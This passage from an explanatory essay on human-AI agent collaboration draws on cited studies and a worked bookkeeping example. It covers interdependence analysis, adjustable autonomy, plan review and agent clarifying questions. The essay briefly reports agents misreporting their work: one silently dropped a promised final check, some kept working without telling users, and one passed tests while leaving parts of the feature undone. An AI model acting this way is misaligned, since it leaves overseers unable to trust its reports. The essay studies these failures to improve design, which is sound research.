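When people play the game together, they send exactly the messages that the agent could not. In *RT4T*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues describe a companion study in which twelve people played in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. About 60 percent of what they said was news about the world, such as where a colour was, or about progress, such as a player announcing that she had picked up a block. None of it was strictly necessary, because a team can finish the game without sharing anything.

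These exchanges became more common as the order of the colours became more complicated and the players' work more interdependent. When the order was simple, people mostly discussed where blocks were and who would fetch what, but when it was complicated, they mostly gave progress updates.

The short account of this study gives no completion times, so it cannot show that talking was worth the effort. Talking also takes little effort for people in the same game, while a written update from an agent may interrupt someone who is concentrating on other work. The study is better evidence of what an agent should be able to report than of how often it should report.

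### Working out where collaboration is needed

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), a later paper from the same group, turns these observations into a design procedure. It separates hard dependencies, where one partner cannot do part of the job without the other, from soft ones, where the partner could manage alone but would do better with help. The updates in the block game are soft dependencies, so a designer who asks only what the agent cannot do will overlook them.

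The central tool is an interdependence analysis table. The designer divides the job into subtasks and lists the knowledge, skills and abilities each one requires. She then picks a performer for each subtask and rates whether that performer can do it reliably, unreliably, only in part, or not at all. Next she rates what every other team member could add: nothing, extra speed, extra reliability, or help the performer cannot do without. She repeats the exercise with the roles swapped, since the agent might also support the person.

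Where help is possible, the designer decides whether to support it and, if so, what the partners must be able to observe, predict and direct. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a robot built by Terrence Fong that could drive around obstacles but could not always determine whether an obstacle was passable. A person could judge this from a picture. To help, she had to see the obstacle, be able to count on the robot to ask before it went on, and have her answer change what it did. Fong met these requirements with a photograph and a yes-or-no question on a handheld computer.

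The same analysis applies to the bookkeeper and her agent from the earlier example. The agent is the performer throughout, and the ratings are invented.

| Subtask | Can the agent do it? | What can the bookkeeper add? | What must the partners be able to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the amounts and dates on invoices | Yes, reliably | Nothing | Nothing |
| Match payments to invoices | Yes, but it slips when a reference is unclear | Reliability, because she knows the suppliers | Observe: she sees the doubtful matches. Predict: she knows the agent will mark them. Direct: she can change a match |
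| Decide how to treat instalments | No, because the firm's rule is not in the files | The rule, which the agent cannot do without | Observe: she sees that the rule is missing. Predict: the agent raises this before it starts matching. Direct: her answer governs all later matches |
| Explain the remaining differences | In part, because some explanations were given by telephone | The missing facts | Observe: she sees which differences have no explanation. Predict: the agent leaves them open and does not guess. Direct: she can fill them in |

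The work in the first row needs no collaboration, and any time she spends watching the agent read invoices is wasted. The third row accounts for the time she spent redoing instalments.

The procedure identifies chances to help but, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, does not directly address the cost of coordination, so the designer has to account for that herself. A quick question about instalments is clearly worth asking. But suppose that reviewing the doubtful matches takes the bookkeeper 5 minutes every month, and that without this review she would spend 40 minutes on a bad match in one month out of ten. The review then takes 5 minutes to save an average of 4, so it is not worth doing for the time alone, though it might be if a bad match also upset a supplier.

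#### The procedure in a robot competition

Johnson and colleagues used the method to prepare for the Virtual Robotics Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Twenty-six teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over rough ground, drive a car and connect a hose. Signals took at least half a second to travel, too long for an operator to help the robot keep its balance, so Johnson's team put a lot of work into making the walking reliable. The operator could easily recognise the hose, so the team wrote no software for that and let the operator drag a virtual hose into place on the screen.

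Picking up the hose was harder to divide. The team first recorded a successful attempt and had the robot replay it. The robot could not detect whether it had gripped the hose, and the operator had no chance to check during the replay, so the attempts failed repeatedly. The team then let the operator step through the recording and see each movement in advance, but a bad movement still meant starting over. Finally, they let the operator change, repeat or skip any step. In the competition, half of the 50 recordings ran without intervention. Eight failed to achieve their goal, and the team recovered from all eight.

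The team won with 52 of 60 points, against 39 for the runner-up, but one win doesn't show how much was due to the method and how much to the skill of the people who used it. The method also took a lot of the operator's attention. In an average hose run, the operator paused the recordings nine times and corrected them seven times. The competition scored completed tasks, speed and the amount of data sent, so it rewarded a system that could recover from trouble, however hard its operator had to work.

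### An agent that adjusts its own autonomy

A designer can also leave part of this decision until the work is under way. In *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (Salikutluk, Schöpper and colleagues, 2024), people processed deliveries in a simulated office with a robot on the far side of a counter. Only the person could handle the documents and only the robot could reach their labels, so neither could finish a folder alone. Either could sort books, throw away rubbish or answer the doorbell when a new delivery arrived. The person could see only part of the room and might not notice the bell.

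Fifty people each played three eight-minute rounds with one of five versions of the robot, ten per version. Four versions had a fixed level of autonomy. One only obeyed, one asked for instructions whenever it judged that a change was needed, one proposed an action and waited for approval, and one acted and then informed the person. The fifth moved between these levels according to rules. It asked which colour of label the person needed when it was unsure, proposed a colour when it was fairly sure, and brought the label without asking when it was confident. It answered the doorbell unprompted if the person was too far away or had not noticed.

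| Version | Mean team score | Mean commands from the person | Messages from the robot per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 206 | 30 | 0 |
| Asks | 197 | 31 | 73 |
| Proposes | 203 | 19 | 38 |
| Acts | 211 | 16 | 5 |
| Adapts | 220 | 17.5 | 21 |

The adaptive robot had the highest score, but scores within each group typically varied by 30 to 37 points, and no two versions differed significantly. The number of accepted deliveries is firmer evidence. Teams accepted significantly more deliveries with the robot that acted and the one that adapted than with the other three. The scores may have been close because people made up for the robot's mistakes, which is work the score does not measure. When the robot brought the wrong label, most people overrode it or switched to a document that the label fitted.

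Salikutluk and colleagues did not measure workload, either by questionnaire or with a second task. The nearest substitute is their count of how often people gave a command or answered the robot, which averaged 29.7 for the obedient robot, 13 for the adaptive one and 8.4 for the one that acted. The published figures are inconsistent, because this count is supposed to include commands, yet people gave the robot that acted 16 commands on average. The order is the same in both counts, with the adaptive robot taking much less directing than the obedient one and slightly more than the one that acted.

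Neither count includes the effort of reading messages. The robot that asked for instructions sent a message about every seven seconds, and people responded to only 27 percent of them. Some participants said they missed messages because they were absorbed in their own work. So the study supports letting an agent act when it is confident, but it doesn't show that an agent that sometimes stops to ask takes less human effort than one that never asks.

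### Whether a competent agent still needs to coordinate

One view is that coordination makes up for weak agents, and that the need for it will fade as they improve. The best support comes from *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022), in which 41 people supervised four simulated drones that photographed soldiers along possible supply routes. In the first condition, people classified each target as friendly, enemy or neutral without help. In the second, the drone suggested a label; in the third, it selected a label and the person confirmed it; in the fourth, it filed the label itself and the person could review it. The drones' labels were about 92 percent accurate.

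Workload on the NASA-TLX and stress were both significantly lower when the drone filed its own labels or the person confirmed them than when people worked unaided or with only a suggestion. People also identified more targets correctly. A suggestion alone brought no significant gain over working unaided. People still had to make every choice by hand, and they had a suggestion to read as well. Letting the drone file its own labels was not significantly better than having the person confirm them.

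These savings came without any negotiation or dialogue, but the job needed little coordination because no drone had to wait for another and each photograph was a separate decision. As the drones took on more of the decision, people corrected fewer of the drones' wrong labels. When the drones filed the labels themselves, people corrected the fewest and also found the fewest targets that the drones had missed. Each mission had only two wrong labels, so this is weaker evidence than the workload scores, but it suggests that some of the saved effort was checking that people should have done. More accurate drones would make this less of a problem.

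Johnson and colleagues hold the opposing view, that interdependence remains however competent the agent becomes. Their block game is the clearest case for it. The agent there never erred, but it still blocked doorways and fetched blocks its partner already had, because skill at fetching blocks gave it no information about what the person was doing. Competence removes the dependence that comes from an agent's weaknesses, but both partners still need the same doorway, and a competent agent still has to be given the firm's rule about instalments.

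That argument shows that some need for coordination will remain, but not how much. In the block game, collisions wasted too little time to show up reliably in the results. Dividing the work differently can also often remove an interdependence. If the person and the agent had searched separate halves of the building, they would have met in fewer doorways. The 2014 version of the method allows for subtasks in which a partner has nothing to add, and the group's earlier paper acknowledges that an agent without a minimum of autonomy is a burden on its team.

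On this evidence, someone choosing an agent should first ask whether they and the agent can work on separate parts of the job. If so, a more competent agent will probably save more effort than one that communicates more. If they have to work on the same thing at once, or if only the person knows what counts as a good result, a more skilled agent will not make up for poor coordination.

### The dispute over "teammates"

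Some researchers object to designing machines as partners at all. The idea has a long history in the study of how people respond to computers. In an experiment with 56 people, Nass, Fogg and Moon (*Can computers be teammates?*, 1996) found that those told they were interdependent with a computer came to see themselves as being on a team with it.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks designers were wrong to conclude that robots should be social or humanlike because many people are willing to respond to them socially. He calls this inference Nass's fallacy in a book excerpt published as *Hitting the Books*. He thinks designs that are neither social nor humanlike might perform better, and he would rather designers use what computers do differently from people, such as huge databases, superhuman sensors and information-rich displays. He was pleased that Clifford Nass later changed his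 mind, writing with Victoria Groom that "robots fail as teammates". They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them.

Shneiderman is right that feeling part of a team does not mean people do less work or get better results. Groom and Nass based their objection on the robots of 2007, and conversation with language models has since improved enough that the objection needs testing again. In the studies described here, though, the label "teammate" mattered less than the design. The team that won the robotics competition called its robot a teammate but succeeded with the kind of display Shneiderman recommends. The operator could view a three-dimensional model of the scene from any angle and pose a virtual arm, which turned red if the real arm could not reach that position.

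The disagreement matters more in practice for whether an agent should try to direct the person. In Johnson and colleagues' account, the person and the agent direct each other, as coworkers do. The people in the simulated office wanted to direct the robot without being directed by it. They were happy for it to answer the door or sort books without asking, but many disliked it when it proposed that they change their own work. One called such requests "inappropriate and going against my own plans". Another was already on the way to answer the doorbell when the robot asked them to. Participants wanted the robot to learn their habits and plan around them, for instance by noticing that one of them always emptied the books out of a box first.

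## Agreeing on the goal with the agent

The bookkeeper spends 30 minutes a month on repair because the files her agent reads don't include the firm's rule on instalments. Suppose she switches to an agent that can negotiate goals. They discuss the job for 5 minutes before it starts, which raises her instructing time from 10 minutes to 15. The agent then handles most instalments correctly, and she redoes only the payments to a few suppliers whose arrangements they didn't discuss, so repair falls to 15 minutes. Watching still takes 15 minutes and checking 20, so her total falls from 75 minutes to 65.

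Discussing the goal saves time when

p × R > N

where N is the time the discussion takes, p is the chance that the agent would otherwise get the point wrong, and R is the repair that the discussion would prevent. For the instalments, R is 15 and N is 5, so the discussion would break even if they caused trouble in only one month out of three. She has to spend N now, though, and can only guess at p and R.

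### What the agent has to keep track of

Two theories from the 1990s set out what partners must have in common before they count as working together. In Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's theory of joint intentions, partners share a goal when they mutually believe that they have not yet reached it and that they all want to, and when they stay committed until they mutually believe that they have reached it, that they cannot, or that the reason for it no longer holds. Mutual belief means that each partner believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on. A partner who privately concludes that the goal is finished, impossible or pointless may stop pursuing it, but must then try to make that conclusion mutual. Partners have a joint intention when they share this kind of commitment to carrying out an action together, knowing that they are doing so. By this standard, an agent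 that finds ten days missing from the bank statement has to tell the bookkeeper that the goal is out of reach, rather than match the remaining transactions and report that it is done.

Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus focused more on the plan. In their theory, SharedPlans, a group has a full shared plan when its members mutually believe that they all intend the group to do the job, agree on a recipe (the steps and the constraints on them), and have someone for every step who can do it and intends to. The other members must also intend that the step succeed, which commits them to helping and to staying out of the way. Groups usually start with only a partial shared plan, in which some steps are missing or have no one to do them, and they commit to filling the gaps.

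Together, the theories give a designer four things that an agent must represent in order to negotiate a goal:

| What the agent represents | In the invoice job |
|---|---|
| The goal | Every payment this month has a matching invoice or an explanation |
| The plan so far | Match by reference, then by amount and date, then list the differences |
| Who is committed to what | The agent matches; the bookkeeper explains anything that suppliers arranged by telephone |
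| What is still open | How to treat instalments |

Her first agent had no equivalent of the last row. It could not mark a question as undecided, so it treated every mismatch as an error.

A document that both partners can edit is enough to hold this information. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built Cocoa, an agent for scientists that writes its plan into the researcher's own project notes, where the researcher can change the steps and assign each one to herself or to the agent. In a laboratory study, 16 researchers could steer Cocoa better than a strong chat-based agent and found it as easy to use. Plans in ordinary use hold less. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that plan files in open-source projects most often contain implementation steps, the files to change, and ways to test the result, so undecided questions are not among the three most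 common parts. It is still unknown whether such files improve the work.

Designers can use these theories without settling whether software can really intend anything. They can check whether the agent's behaviour fits the commitments in the plan, and whether the agent tells its partner when it drops a commitment.

A person can reach this kind of agreement by writing the whole plan herself, choosing an existing one, correcting the agent's draft, or answering the agent's questions until it can write a plan.

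### Writing everything down first

Agents can succeed far more often when they receive complete instructions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 programming tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. When the agents received only the client's incomplete opening request, GPT-5.6 Luna delivered software that passed every test in 6 percent of the tasks, and GLM-5.3 Flash did so in 5 percent. With the complete requirements, the figures rose to 75 and 71 percent.

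However, a language model compiled those requirements afterwards from the whole conversation between client and freelancer, when the client had already worked out what they wanted, and no client had written them down in advance. Many requirements came up only during the conversation, but in conversations where this happened, an average of 69 percent of the late ones appeared in the first quarter.

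A person who tries to write everything down has to guess what the agent doesn't know. The bookkeeper may never mention instalments because everyone in her office knows about them, just as Klein's assistant sent the slides without the handouts because nobody had said there were any. She may also spend ten minutes explaining what an invoice number is, which the agent already knows. Detailed instructions are most worthwhile when she already has them in some form, such as a manual for new staff, or when nobody will be available to answer questions while the agent works. They are a poor choice for small jobs. Two of the ten practitioners interviewed for *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) often sent small changes straight to the agent because planning could slow them down.

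### Calling a plan by name

A football captain can call out the name of a play and expect ten other people to know where to run. The name is enough because the team built common ground in training by agreeing on what each play involves.

Raja Parasuraman and colleagues (2005) tested this idea with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag in which one person commands a team of four or eight robots. People could steer individual robots by setting waypoints, or call plays that the robots carried out together. *Mixed-initiative multirobot control in USAR* (Wang and Lewis, 2007) reviews these experiments and a related series by Squire and colleagues. Missions were faster and more successful when people called plays than when they set waypoints. Performance also improved when people could choose between the two, but they reported a higher workload. Squire and colleagues had observed that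 switching between levels of control and between robots takes mental effort, which may partly explain the higher workload.

The extra workload comes from having to choose between control modes, and Wang and Lewis report none from plays themselves. A bookkeeper who can either call a "month-end match" play or direct the agent payment by payment has to decide each month which to do, and may be tempted to step in halfway. Stepping in does not always help. In another study that Wang and Lewis describe, on simulated firefighting, human intervention made a team of agents perform worse, apparently because the plans were too complicated for the person to follow.

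Coding agents now have something like plays, called "skills", which are files of instructions that the agent loads when it needs them. Suppose the bookkeeper takes 20 minutes to write one for the month-end job, including the instalment rule, and no longer needs the 5-minute discussion. She recovers the time spent writing it after four months. If the rule changes and nobody updates the file, the agent will repeat the mistake every month, with no discussion in which she might catch it. Named plans therefore take the least effort for work that recurs in nearly the same form.

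### Correcting a draft

Most coding agents offer a "plan mode", in which the agent studies the project and drafts a plan, and the person revises it before any work begins. The reasoning follows the formula above. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes an agent for web tasks, aims to spend interaction effort early to save more later, and to reveal missing common ground while it is still easy to fix. Reading a draft also takes less effort than writing one, if the draft is good.

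He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested what happens when people edit such drafts. Their analysis covered 248 people who did six everyday online tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card, with an agent that drafted a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. About half could edit the plan. On the researchers' scale of 1 to 5, editing raised the worst plan's rating from 2.0 to about 2.3. But three of the plans were already perfect, and editing lowered their average ratings to between 4.3 and 4.8. In one of those three tasks, the agent got the right result for 95 percent of people who took no part in planning or execution, and for 75 percent of those who could edit the plan only. Taking part in planning also significantly affected mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and the load was higher for people who took part in both stages.

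So editing helps when the agent's draft is bad and the person can tell. Agents draft better plans now than they did in early 2025, so people have fewer bad drafts to fix and are more likely to make a good one worse. The people in the study had no stake in these bookings, though, and none of them had a private rule about instalments. A person can add the most to a plan when she knows something the agent could not have found out.

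How she makes a correction also affects how much effort it takes. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 13 people repaired faulty plans shown on screen as diagrams of linked steps. They could edit a step by hand, comment on the whole plan and let a language model rewrite it, comment on a selected part, or have the model merge or split steps. Participants found editing by hand precise but laborious. Commenting on the whole plan took little effort but felt like rolling dice, because the model might break something else. Most used comments for large changes and manual edits for small ones.

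Having the model rewrite the whole plan may need less manual tidying than people think. The researchers also gave a language model 1,150 plans that they had deliberately broken, each with a comment describing the repair. When the model rewrote the whole plan, it left at least 97 percent of the unaffected steps unchanged, on average, for every type of repair. On the maths problems, where the researchers could run the repaired plans, 84 percent gave the right answer, compared with 55 percent when the model saw and rewrote only the selected part. The comments in this test named the exact steps to change, and a vaguer comment might do more damage.

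#### Ten more minutes of planning

Felder and colleagues then measured how long a more thorough review takes. In their system, Waypoint, every plan lists the agent's assumptions with the evidence for each, marks unusual decisions, and ends each phase with tests that the work must pass. Developers can comment on any part, reject an assumption, or add a test. Sixteen people with software experience each planned one new feature for a bookmark manager with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without help.

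| | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to review and revise the plan | 18.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| Separate requests and comments from the developers | 83 | 54 |
| Agreed changes that the agent then carried out | 31 of 33 | 11 of 18 |
| Mean running time of the agent | 21.7 minutes | 15.0 minutes |

The review times include the agent's revisions, so developers spent less time than these figures suggest. With Waypoint, they felt more in control and asked for tests or evidence 20 times, compared with 6 times without it. Review took more than twice as long with Waypoint, an extra ten minutes, but a company relying only on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire would have missed this because none of its six scales differed significantly.

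The extra planning made no difference to the test results. All 32 programs passed, and so did 16 more that agents wrote without a plan. But the tests were not very thorough. One program passed even though the agent had stopped halfway and left out the web and mobile parts of the feature. Nobody in the study had to use, check or repair the finished programs, so it is unknown whether ten more minutes of review would have saved ten minutes afterwards. At most, the study shows that agents more often kept to what people had asked for, but the sample was small and the two sets of requests also differed in kind.

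Planning together is therefore most worth the effort on large jobs where a wrong assumption would be hard to undo. Fourteen of the 16 participants said Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes, and one would switch back to the faster mode for a small bug fix.

### Letting the agent ask

Unlike the other methods, questions don't require the person to guess what the agent is missing. Imai and colleagues found only that early questioning was associated with productive sessions, but Li and colleagues varied the opportunity to ask. Besides the runs with no client and with complete requirements, they ran one in which the agent could question a client without limit before it started to code. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate rose from 6 to 49 percent and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 5 to 39 percent, more than half of the gain they got from complete requirements.

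The agents also passed more tasks when they asked their questions before coding. When the same two models could ask questions while coding, they passed only 26 and 13 percent of the tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused new answers with assumptions they had already built into the code.

The agents stopped asking too soon. On average, the nine models in the main comparison had obtained full information on only 34 to 54 percent of the hidden requirements when they decided they were ready. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, the models later described it wrongly in 3 to 6 percent of cases.

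These figures don't include the client's time, because the client was another language model that had the complete requirements. Another model checked each of its replies and sent back 561 out of 4,418, about half of which were wrong. A real client answers from memory, may take a day to reply, and has nobody checking the answers. A few dozen questions are probably still worth asking on a $4,000 project, but that doesn't mean they are worth asking for an hour's work.

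#### Questions that waste the person's time

In the invoice job, questions can quickly use up the saving. Suppose the agent asks the bookkeeper ten one-minute questions, and only the ones about instalments matter. The discussion now takes 10 minutes and her total is 70 minutes. With twenty questions her total is 80 minutes, and she would have been better off with the agent that never asks.

*Asking What Matters* (2026), which studied clarifying questions from coding agents to a simulated user, found that excess questions can waste effort without improving the result. Irrelevant answers can even make the result worse by distracting the agent and cancelling out what it has learned. To ask useful questions, an agent also has to notice when it is missing information. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested language models on software problems with details removed and found that they struggled to tell complete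 instructions from incomplete ones. An agent with this weakness will ask for information it could have looked up and fail to ask for information it needs from the user.

An agent should search the files before asking the person a question, and a designer should judge the agent by the repairs its questions prevent. Asking questions is the lowest-effort way to agree on the goal when the person knows facts that are not written down, can answer in a few words, and could not easily list the facts unprompted.

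### Negotiating all the way through

The user and the agent can keep working out the goal after the task begins. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) compared agents that talk to the user throughout with agents that receive a request and work alone. In its test environment, which later supplied most of Imai and colleagues' sessions, either partner can edit the shared document or send a message at any time. At each step, the agent first decides whether to work, write to the person or wait.

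Ninety-nine people worked with an agent built on GPT-4o in 150 sessions. They preferred the joint result to that of an autonomous agent given the same opening request for 86 percent of the travel plans, 74 percent of the table analyses and 66 percent of the related-work sections. Much of the advantage probably came from information that only the user had, which a better model would also lack.

The comparison covered quality but not the effort users put into the joint result. The autonomous agent needed one request. With the collaborative agent, users read and answered messages, and between 21 and 32 percent of their actions were direct work on the task, such as editing the document. Both T and C increased. The satisfaction scores suggest where this was worthwhile. Users rated the sessions on tables 4.06 out of 5, since the agent wrote and ran the code while they thought up further questions.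 They rated the related-work sessions 3.06. They had firm views about how to organise the papers and often ended up dictating the work step by step, so they were again giving detailed instructions, but with extra conversation.

Shao and colleagues also found communication failures in 65 percent of the sessions, such as an agent that kept working without telling the user. In a separate test with simulated users and a limit of 30 steps, the collaborative GPT-4o agent finished 74 percent of the travel plans, compared with 87 percent for the autonomous one, but the plans it finished were better. Real users always ended up with a finished product, which the researchers attributed to the users' determination to complete the task. In other words, the users made up for the agent's failures with their own effort.

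#### The agent as manager

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, reversed the usual arrangement by having the agent divide the job into parts and decide who should do each one. The agent calls on the person, much as it would call a search engine, when a step needs human judgment or creativity, information that only she has, or her permission. It learns what she is good at, what she prefers and what she wants to decide herself from a questionnaire she fills in the day before.

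Thirty-two people each did two similar tasks, one with this agent and one with an ordinary assistant that used the same model, GPT-4o, and waited for them to direct it. Half planned trips and half outlined stories. Travel plans made with the agent that led met 87 percent of the requirements, compared with 73 percent for the ordinary assistant, and an automatic grader gave its stories 68, compared with 59. Reported mental effort in story writing was about 20 percent lower with the agent that led, at 71 compared with 88. It was also lower in travel planning, but not significantly (p = 0.08). One participant described a "management burden" with the ordinary assistant, and others explained that they had to keep writing prompts and checking the output.

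This is the best evidence here that negotiation can improve a result and take less effort, because both agents ran on the same model and the same people used both. But every session lasted 15 minutes, so the study could not show that negotiation saves time, and the effort score does not include the questionnaire from the day before. Some participants felt "carried along" by the agent. The office workers in Salikutluk and colleagues' study objected more strongly when the robot proposed changes to their work. They had their own plans, whereas someone with a blank page and 15 minutes may welcome directions. The bookkeeper has done her job for years and would probably react more like the office workers.

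### Approving a plan without reading it

All of these methods assume that people understand what they approve. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, of whom six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them without scrutiny, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One had become so used to confirming that he described his responses as "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". A company that requires approval may therefore learn little from it. In one system that requires engineers to approve a coding plan before work starts, they approved 82 percent of the plans, but it is impossible to tell from that figure alone whether the plans were good or the engineers had not read them.

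Prompts to approve individual actions cause the same problem on a larger scale. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that the user's review played a part in 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 reports, the user had allowed every action without prompts, sometimes because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of them in a session.

Skimming a plan can be sensible. One practitioner in Felder and colleagues' study spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Others accepted unclear plans because they could easily undo the work, so R in the formula above is small for them. Another practitioner skipped a section that would have saved 30 minutes during deployment, and could not have known in advance which section would matter.

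People can also read a plan and still misjudge it. *Plan-Then-Execute* tested whether people's trust in each plan matched its quality. It did for at least 75 percent of people in every group on the three sound plans, but for no more than 27 percent in any group on the three flawed ones. Most people trusted whatever plan they saw, and being able to edit the flawed plans made no significant difference. Waypoint's layout may not solve this. Its users were significantly more willing to let the agent carry out the plan, but they did no better on a short quiz about the project and the plan they had just approved.

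### Assuming that the partner has agreed

An agent can also take agreement for granted by filling a gap in the instructions with a guess and carrying on as though the person had chosen it, as the bookkeeper's first agent did with instalments. In SharedPlans terms, it treats a partial plan as a full one. Waypoint guards against this by making the agent reread its finished draft for assumptions it used but did not state. For each one, the agent must point to evidence in the project, name the source or test that supports it, or explain what will go wrong if it is false. Developers rated their ability to judge the plan's assumptions at 3.8 out of 5 with a list of these assumptions and 3.1 without it.

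The person can make the opposite mistake and assume that the agent will do what the plan says. Some developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews treated the plan as a stand-in for the work and reviewed the code less carefully. In Felder and colleagues' study, seven of the 18 agreed changes in the ordinary plans never happened, or happened only in part. Six of the seven concerned planned tests, final checks or delivery in small steps. One developer had the agent promise, in the accepted plan, to compare its work with every requirement at the end, but the agent finished without doing so. Under Cohen and Levesque's theory, a partner may drop such a commitment only for a good reason and must tell the other partner. The developer would have found out only by reading the log.

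Even a full list of assumptions leaves out those that neither partner knows about. One practitioner received a plan that depended on a network connection that another team's rules made impossible. The rule was deep in that team's wiki, where the agent had not looked.

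## Letting the agent report its state and ask for help

After agreeing on the goal with her agent, the bookkeeper still spends 15 minutes watching it, 20 checking its work and 15 fixing mistakes. Suppose she switches to an agent that also shows a running count of matched payments, marks the matches it doubts, and asks her for help when it gets stuck. She looks in less often, checks the marked matches first and has fewer matches to redo. But the agent asks six questions over the morning, one at a time, while she is writing a budget. She spends 1 minute answering each question and another 4 getting back into the budget.

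| Activity | Agent that agrees on the goal | Agent that also reports and asks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing | 15 | 15 |
| Watching | 15 | 5 |
| Answering | 0 | 30 |
| Checking | 20 | 15 |
| Repairing | 15 | 5 |
| Total minutes | 65 | 70 |

The reports save 15 minutes of watching and checking, and she can read them when it suits her. The questions save 10 minutes of repair but take 30 minutes of her time. If the agent reported its state and never asked anything, the job would take her 50 minutes.

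### What an agent can signal

An agent can tell a person at least five things about itself:

| Signal | In the invoice job | What it can spare her |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 140 of 200 payments matched | Opening the working file to see how far it has got |
| Intention | Foreign payments come next, matched by date | Finding out afterwards that it used the wrong method |
| Confidence | Sure of 188 matches, unsure of 12 | Checking all 200 equally carefully |
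| Approaching limits | The last week's bank data is missing, so the work will stop at the 24th | Discovering the gap on the day the accounts are due |
| Need for help | Is this payment an instalment? | Redoing the payments it would have guessed wrong |

Progress and intention should be the easiest to report, because the agent has a record of what it has done and usually a plan for what comes next, while the other three require it to judge its own work.

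Reporting more is not always better. Scali and Macredie, in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, define transparency as an agent's ability to make others aware of its goals, actions, reasoning and expectations. They argue that people can absorb less of this when they are short of time or have more to track. In their example, a software navigator directs a human pilot to a series of places. When there are only a few, it can give each position and the order of the visits. When new ones arrive too fast for the pilot to follow, it could switch to a rough map of where they are densest, plus the exact position of the next stop. In the same way, an agent handling 20 payments could list them all, while one handling 2,000 might give a count for each supplier. Scali and Macredie had not tested the idea, and they warn that the rough map loses detail and that the pilot must have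 practised with both kinds of report.

### Why fixed thresholds fail

An agent also has to decide when to ask the bookkeeper about a doubt. The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, such as asking whenever it is less than 80 percent sure. As with discussing the goal, asking saves time only when the chance of a mistake times the time needed to repair it (p × R) exceeds N, which is now the 5 minutes each question takes her.

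Suppose the agent is 85 percent sure how to treat a supplier with dozens of payments, and a mistake would take her 40 minutes to fix. The expected repair time is 0.15 × 40 = 6 minutes, so the agent should ask, but under the rule it doesn't, and she learns of the problem too late. Suppose it is also only 70 percent sure about a single payment that she could correct in 3 minutes. The expected repair time is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 minutes, so it should carry on, but the rule makes it ask. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because at 60 percent the agent asks neither question and at 90 percent it asks both.

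The agent should ask when p > N / R, a threshold that changes with the size of the possible repair and with how busy she is. Even this better rule fails if the agent misjudges p, its chance of being wrong. If it estimates 10 percent and the true figure is 30 percent, it will stay silent about a 20-minute repair that it ought to ask about.

### Whether the agent notices that it needs help

Robots asked people for help long before language models did. Terrence Fong could program his robot to ask about obstacles because he knew in advance what it would be unsure about. An agent that does office work or writes software will be unsure about things nobody anticipated, so it has to notice for itself when its instructions are incomplete or its work has gone wrong.

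#### Missing information

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, took 48 computer tasks with complete instructions, such as setting access permissions on a directory, and wrote six versions of each in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either vague or absent. Five language models attempted every version in four different harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees. These are the results for complete instructions and for the versions that left something out:

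| What was missing | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Estimated gain from answering the agents' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 24.1 points |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 9.6 points |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2 points |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked something and replaced its result with the average for the same model, harness and task with complete instructions. This assumes that the person answers fully and the agent uses the answer well, so the estimated gains are probably too high.

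A missing constraint is harder for an agent to notice than a missing goal, because the agent can finish the job without knowing that it broke a rule. But agents did little better when the instructions mentioned the constraints vaguely. They finished the job and followed the constraints in 33.7 percent of those runs, and answers to their questions would have added an estimated 3.1 points. The bookkeeper should therefore state prohibitions before the agent starts, such as not marking a disputed invoice as paid, rather than rely on it to ask.

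How often agents asked for help depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6 percent of runs with incomplete instructions, while those in the other three harnesses averaged between 8.5 and 10.7 percent. A company that chooses an agent by its model alone may therefore get one that rarely asks for help.

Some agents ask more questions than others without gaining more from them. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks that models could do with full instructions, then let the agents question a simulated user. On tasks that required choosing the right tools, being able to ask raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 points each, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions as Claude. On software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11 percent of runs and gained nothing, while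 GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent and gained 22 points. A model can therefore ask too little on one kind of task and about the right amount on another. Newer models have since replaced both.

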